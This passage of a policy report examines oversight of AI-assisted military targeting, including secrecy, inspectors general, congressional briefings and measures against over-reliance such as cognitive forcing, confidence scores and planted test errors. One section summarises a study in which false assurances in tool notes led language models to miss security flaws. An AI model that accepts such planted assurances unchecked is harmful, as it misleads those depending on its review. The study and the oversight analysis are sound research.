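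Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during that campaign. The military acknowledged about two-thirds as many deaths but only a tenth as many incidents. Some of the incidents it did not acknowledge may have been false reports. Still, if the military tends to acknowledge only large incidents, analysts will learn little from the small ones, where repeated software errors would be most likely to show up. In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026).

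Officials also withhold information without classifying it. After Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its AI office and removed most of its leaders' names from its website. In November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven, although the appointment had been public in August. A unit with a complaint about the software can presumably still find the right person, but a journalist or a victim's lawyer may not be able to.

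### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If software finds 90 out of 100 missile launchers in the open but only 30 out of 100 under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who saw that result would know which netting to buy. Publishing an intercepted call may reveal whose phone an agency is tapping, and someone who learns they are on a target list will hide. Allies share intelligence on the condition that nobody publishes it.

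These reasons apply much more strongly to some facts than to others.

| Fact | What an enemy could do with it | Who is kept from checking |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which software misses launchers | Hide them cheaply | Outside testers |
| Civilian vehicles it labels as military, by type and weather | Build decoys, or park beside lookalikes | Allied units and outside testers |
| Its overall rate of false labels | Very little | Legislators and the public |
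| Whether AI helped to choose a target struck last year | Little, unless it exposes a new sensor | Researchers and victims' families |
| The intercept behind a nomination | Change phones or networks | The person accused |

A military could publish the third and fourth facts while protecting most of what it needs to hide. The second is harder to publish because the details could help an enemy make the software waste missiles. Allied units need those details, but governments already have ways to share secrets with allies.

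Secrecy can also protect officials. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider who can't see a document can't tell why it is secret. The reported plan to hold back the Minab findings until after the midterm elections, if accurate, was more about keeping them from voters than from the enemy.

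A Pentagon memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. The Pentagon is now trying out AI to help manage classification. This could lead to the release of documents that have stayed secret only because nobody had time to read them. But a model trained on decades of overly cautious classification decisions may repeat that caution, and an official who accepts its "secret" label without reading the document is also relying on AI too much. Such errors would be hard to notice because few people could see the documents and challenge their classification.

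### Cleared inspectors and closed briefings

Some overseers are cleared to see classified work. Inspectors general and many Government Accountability Office auditors can read it and question the people involved, and members of Congress can hear about it in closed briefings. These overseers have been better at finding problems than at getting them fixed.

After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Air Force's inspector general reviewed classified material and told reporters about two months later that confirmation bias had contributed to the deaths of ten civilians. The military could explain the human error in public without revealing details of its sensors. But the military had first defended the strike, and changed its account only after The New York Times cast serious doubt on it.

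Inspectors general can't order anyone to act on their findings. In the civilian-protection case, DoD OIG recommended a plan to ensure that the Pentagon complied with the law. The under secretary for policy replied that a plan was unnecessary. The Joint Staff partly agreed with a second recommendation, on sharing guidance and bias training, but proposed no action to carry it out. Both recommendations remain unresolved.

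Officials had responded better to an earlier review of how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) made two recommendations. The AI office had completed one by publication and agreed to address the other. Officials probably find it easier to accept advice on procedures than to restore a programme their superiors want to cut. Their response will be tested again by an evaluation that DoD OIG (2026) announced in May, of how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and attacks targets.

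Auditors can also be too slow. The Responsible AI audit began in September 2024 and took 25 months. While it was under way, the number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026. In an email, the Pentagon agreed to both of the audit's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But it has not yet carried out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, and the auditors have now suggested that Congress consider ordering it to do so.

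Secrecy also slows these overseers down. GAO found that cuts to secure workspace had made it harder for the testing office to oversee classified programmes. Even testers with the right clearance may have to wait for a secure room to read a file.

Congress has more power, since it can change the law and withhold money. The casualty report that acknowledged the deaths in Yemen exists because Congress began requiring one in 2018, and hardly any other military publishes anything like it. Airwars also points out that the report omits the US attacks on alleged drug boats, and that earlier editions were late and full of errors. Congress has also required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

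Members of Congress have also used public hearings. In May 2026 they questioned Army leaders about the cuts to civilian protection, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Oliverio reports that witnesses in Washington warned them on 16 September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. Neither hearing could cover classified details, which are discussed in closed briefings.

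The best-documented test of closed briefings is the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme, which began in 2002 and did not involve AI. The CIA briefed only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee until September 2006, and some of what it told Congress was inaccurate. The committee's staff found the inaccuracies by going through more than six million pages of the agency's records, and the committee published a summary of its study in 2014. Overseers with security clearances can therefore uncover a great deal if they have access to the original documents and years to read them.

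A briefing on AI targeting could mislead in the same way even if every statement in it is true. If a senator asks whether a person approved every strike, the answer will probably be yes. The senator would learn more by asking how long each approval took and how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected that day, and then asking to see the logs.

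## Which measures help people rely on AI only as far as it deserves?

Telling reviewers who approve every target in 20 seconds to be more careful will do little if they have no more time, no other evidence and no idea where the software fails. Training, screen design and procedures can each address part of this problem. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from medicine, driving and online experiments, because armed forces have published few tests of their own.

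A good measure also has to leave people willing to accept correct advice. If a new procedure leads reviewers to reject 20 more wrong targets but also 200 more correct ones, it may only have made them more suspicious of all the AI's recommendations.

### Training that includes the failures

Training can teach people where a system goes wrong, so they know which output to check. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and cite Tesla's driver-assistance software as a cautionary example. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it updated the software to make the alerts more prominent but added no training or certification. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and the federal safety regulator opened a new investigation four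 months later.

Training people to recognise cognitive biases has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after learning about common biases and how to counter them. In another experiment, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors. Both studies dealt with people's own reasoning rather than their use of advice from software, so they are at best indirect evidence about reliance on AI.

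Showing people an AI's failures can also make them rely on it too little. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to a human adviser even if the AI is usually better. Trainers could reduce this risk by showing the software's record beside the trainees' own. If the software mislabels 5 of 100 images and the class mislabels 12, the trainees learn that it makes mistakes, but fewer than they do. If four of its five mistakes were in snow, they also learn to check its labels when there is snow. That lesson goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

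### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the software's can compare the two. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing, because they make people think before accepting advice. In the experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, though people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

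The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task resembles nominating a suspected militant more than most laboratory tasks do, since both involve judging from incomplete information whether a person is dangerous. The volunteers in the drone simulation also answered before the robot did, and most still deferred to its random answers.

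In a targeting cell, a forcing step could require a reviewer to look at a recent, unlabelled image and write down what the building seems to be before seeing the software's answer. This helps if the image contains enough to support an opinion. A reviewer with 20 seconds will probably type anything to get to the next screen. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, warns that forcing steps can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. It would make sense to save these steps for cases where the evidence is weak or many people could die.

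### Confidence figures and explanations

A confidence score helps if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 labels marked "90%", about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are correct, the score encourages over-reliance, and if 99 are, reviewers waste time on unneeded checks.

The accuracy shown on screen also has to change with conditions. Based on data from Air Force Times, a screen that always showed Maven's overall accuracy of about 60% would make its labels in bad conditions look at least twice as reliable as they were.

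The argument for such figures is clearer than the evidence that they improve decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists them among the remedies researchers have tried and describes the results as complex. The West Point cadets paid attention to whether an adviser was described as "tested", but that description did not indicate how accurate it was. A misleading figure could therefore do harm because people use it.

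A confidence figure can be accurate but not measure what the decision depends on. Software might correctly report 98% confidence that an image shows a two-storey building, yet have no information about who uses the building. Such a figure would not have revealed the false record at Minab.

Explanations can make advice easier to check or merely more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If software circles a launch tube in an image, an analyst can look at the tube. If it writes that a man's movements "match those of known commanders", the analyst learns little without seeing the movements and knowing how many civilians move in similar ways. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a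 language model's answers were. Militaries should therefore test explanations by counting how many wrong answers people accept with and without them. Asking people whether an explanation was helpful could favor explanations that are merely persuasive.

### Sources, dates and a second look

Showing the source and date of every item lets a reviewer see that a photograph is seven years old, or that two claims came from one database. There is little direct evidence that this makes reviewers check more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that clickable sources influence people's trust in AI. If links raise trust among people who never open them, they would make over-reliance worse.

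The date shown on a record has to be the date of its evidence. If a clerk saved a record again in 2025 without looking at a new image, a reader who sees "updated 2025" can't tell that the building was last checked in 2016.

A visible date also fails if people can freely ignore it. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike because they did not want to significantly delay the war's first target lists, according to *Pearls and Irritations' US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*. A stricter program could block approval of a building as a target until someone attached an image from the past 30 days. Commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency, and a log would record how often they used it.

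A second source is most useful when it does not share the first one's data. Defense One (2026) argues that targeting at Minab moved too fast to compare the Defense Intelligence Agency's record with data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on human decisions with AI, lists second opinions among the methods with positive results. Independent sources can also be wrong, since a public map may be out of date and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A conflict between sources is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which one is right.

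US doctrine already includes target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but vetting is optional. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a former senior intelligence official calls it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used vetting before attacking Iran.

### What changed after Minab

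Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anything odd or inconsistent, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

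These changes address the right failure, since reviewers at Minab needed newer evidence more than better image recognition. Some also resemble work that the Pentagon had cut. The civilian-protection programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm to civilians over the past year.

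Maven still cannot correct the military's official target database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from today's list, the old record could return in next month's plan unless someone also corrects the database. Nobody did so after an analyst's 2019 note about Minab. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years late.

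No published results show how well Palantir's new checks work. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Palantir therefore has a commercial reason to advertise the checks, which makes independent testing more valuable.

Tests of software that flags doubtful targets should measure whether reviewers keep investigating the flags and how much attention they give to unflagged targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and the software flags nine of them along with 10% of the rest. Reviewers receive 108 flags, of which 99 are false alarms. At 20 minutes each, they can investigate all the flags in 36 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. But with so many false alarms, they may start to dismiss flags, and they will probably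 give the one civilian building the software missed less attention than they would have otherwise.

### Can one AI check another?

A second AI will probably repeat the first one's mistakes if it reads the same record. If it instead examines a new photograph of the building, without being told what the building is supposed to be, its answer will at least be based on different evidence.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a related problem in software security. They asked language models to judge whether code contained security flaws, and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely described a missing safeguard as present, and others falsely described an existing one as missing.

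The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false warnings never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the safeguard and found it. Telling models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. Checking each note separately against the code, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

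The result comes from code rather than target lists, but it suggests which claims need a separate check. A model asked to review the whole file may accept an assurance such as "verified military site, no civilians present" without checking it. A better test would be to give the model only the latest image, ask what the building is, and compare the answer with the record. Two models could still make the same mistake about an unusual building, so even if the answer matched the record, a person would still need to check when the stakes are high.

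### Planting errors to see who catches them

A commander can measure how well reviewers check an AI's recommendations by adding some that are known to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a targeting cell, each planted target would need a hidden tag that stops it from being passed to a weapon. There seem to be no published results from such a test in a real targeting cell.

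Suppose a commander plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the rough 95% range runs from 39% to 78%. The reviewers are evidently reading at least some of what they approve, and they are very unlikely to be catching nine errors in ten, but the commander cannot tell whether they catch more than half. If a day's list contained 50 similar errors, about 20 would get through, with a range of roughly 11 to 31.

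The test also does not show that another team, which caught 15 of 20, is better, because chance could easily explain a difference of three. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the range would narrow to about 53–67%.

The overall rate can also hide the most important result.

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the image | 10 | 10 | 72–100% |
| Visible only in another source | 10 | 2 | 6–51% |
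| Both kinds | 20 | 12 | 39–78% |

This team looks carefully at images and rarely consults anything else. If its real errors come mostly from outdated records, the 60% figure is far too optimistic. More training in image analysis would not help much, but access to recent records might.

Planted errors can mislead in other ways. Reviewers who encounter one error in every ten targets will expect errors, and may catch more of them than they would on an ordinary day. Planting one per 100 is more realistic, but the test then needs 2,000 recommendations to include 20 errors, which is about two weeks' work for six people who spend 20 minutes on each recommendation. A team that rejected every target would catch all 20 errors, so the commander should also record how many sound targets the reviewers reject.

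### Limits on workload and reports of near misses

Limiting the number of targets per reviewer preserves time for checking, because a commander who wants more targets reviewed has to find more reviewers. Direct military evidence for a limit is lacking, so the argument for it is based on the earlier arithmetic about review time. The limit would fail if commanders relabelled planned targets as urgent to avoid it, or if reviewers spent the extra minutes rereading the same record.

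Near-miss reports let people learn from errors that somebody caught in time. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship was such an error, and a useful report to other commands would include what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered and who noticed the mistake. Civil aviation has long collected confidential near-miss reports, including through a system NASA runs in the United States. The number of reports can't be used to measure the error rate, because it may rise when people make more mistakes or when they become more honest about them.

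People will not report mistakes if doing so ends their careers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that apparent over-reliance can come from attempts to avoid responsibility, and punishing every admitted error would encourage such attempts. But protection for honest reports cannot cover someone who knowingly ignored a warning.

After a serious failure, a command may need to suspend an AI system as well as learn from what happened. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, criticises the Pentagon for having no public rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Hudson points to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. A military version could suspend AI nominations of buildings as targets while leaving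 missile defence running. Someone outside the unit would need to count the failures, because a unit facing suspension has a reason to record fewer.

### What slower targeting costs

All these measures take time, and delay can kill people too. A mobile launcher that survives while analysts check a label may fire at a city. Defense One says speed helps US forces move faster than an enemy can react, and International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that Maven helped prioritise strikes that weakened Iran's ability to retaliate in the first days. If so, Maven probably saved lives, but outsiders cannot estimate how many because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on its performance in the war.

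Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as missile launchers and is right about 90. The other ten each carry two civilians. A 20-minute check would identify eight of those ten and save 16 people, but it would also give 30 of the real launchers time to fire one missile each. If the missiles killed one person for every two fired, the delay would lead to 15 deaths, almost as many as the check prevented. If they killed an average of one person each, 30 people would die. In that case, a two-minute check, or better testing before the war, might be the most a commander could justify.

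Speed does not guarantee the result commanders want. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region almost nine months after the first strikes. Nobody can say whether a slower campaign would have gone better. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, adds that a lawful strike can still divide allies or lose the cooperation of local people. Under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser asks whether an attack would be lawful, and then a policy adviser asks "should we?" Summers wants governments to agree now on which of these judgements people must keep making.

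Delay usually matters least for fixed sites chosen in advance, such as bridges, depots and bases. Planners could have checked the school at Minab in the months before the war, and looked at one new image shortly before the attack, without delaying the first strike. Some fixed sites are urgent on the day, such as a command post whose staff may leave, but that is a reason to verify the building early.

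Early checking requires staff. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the posts. An armed force that waits for a war to rebuild that workforce will still be training reviewers when the first target lists are due.
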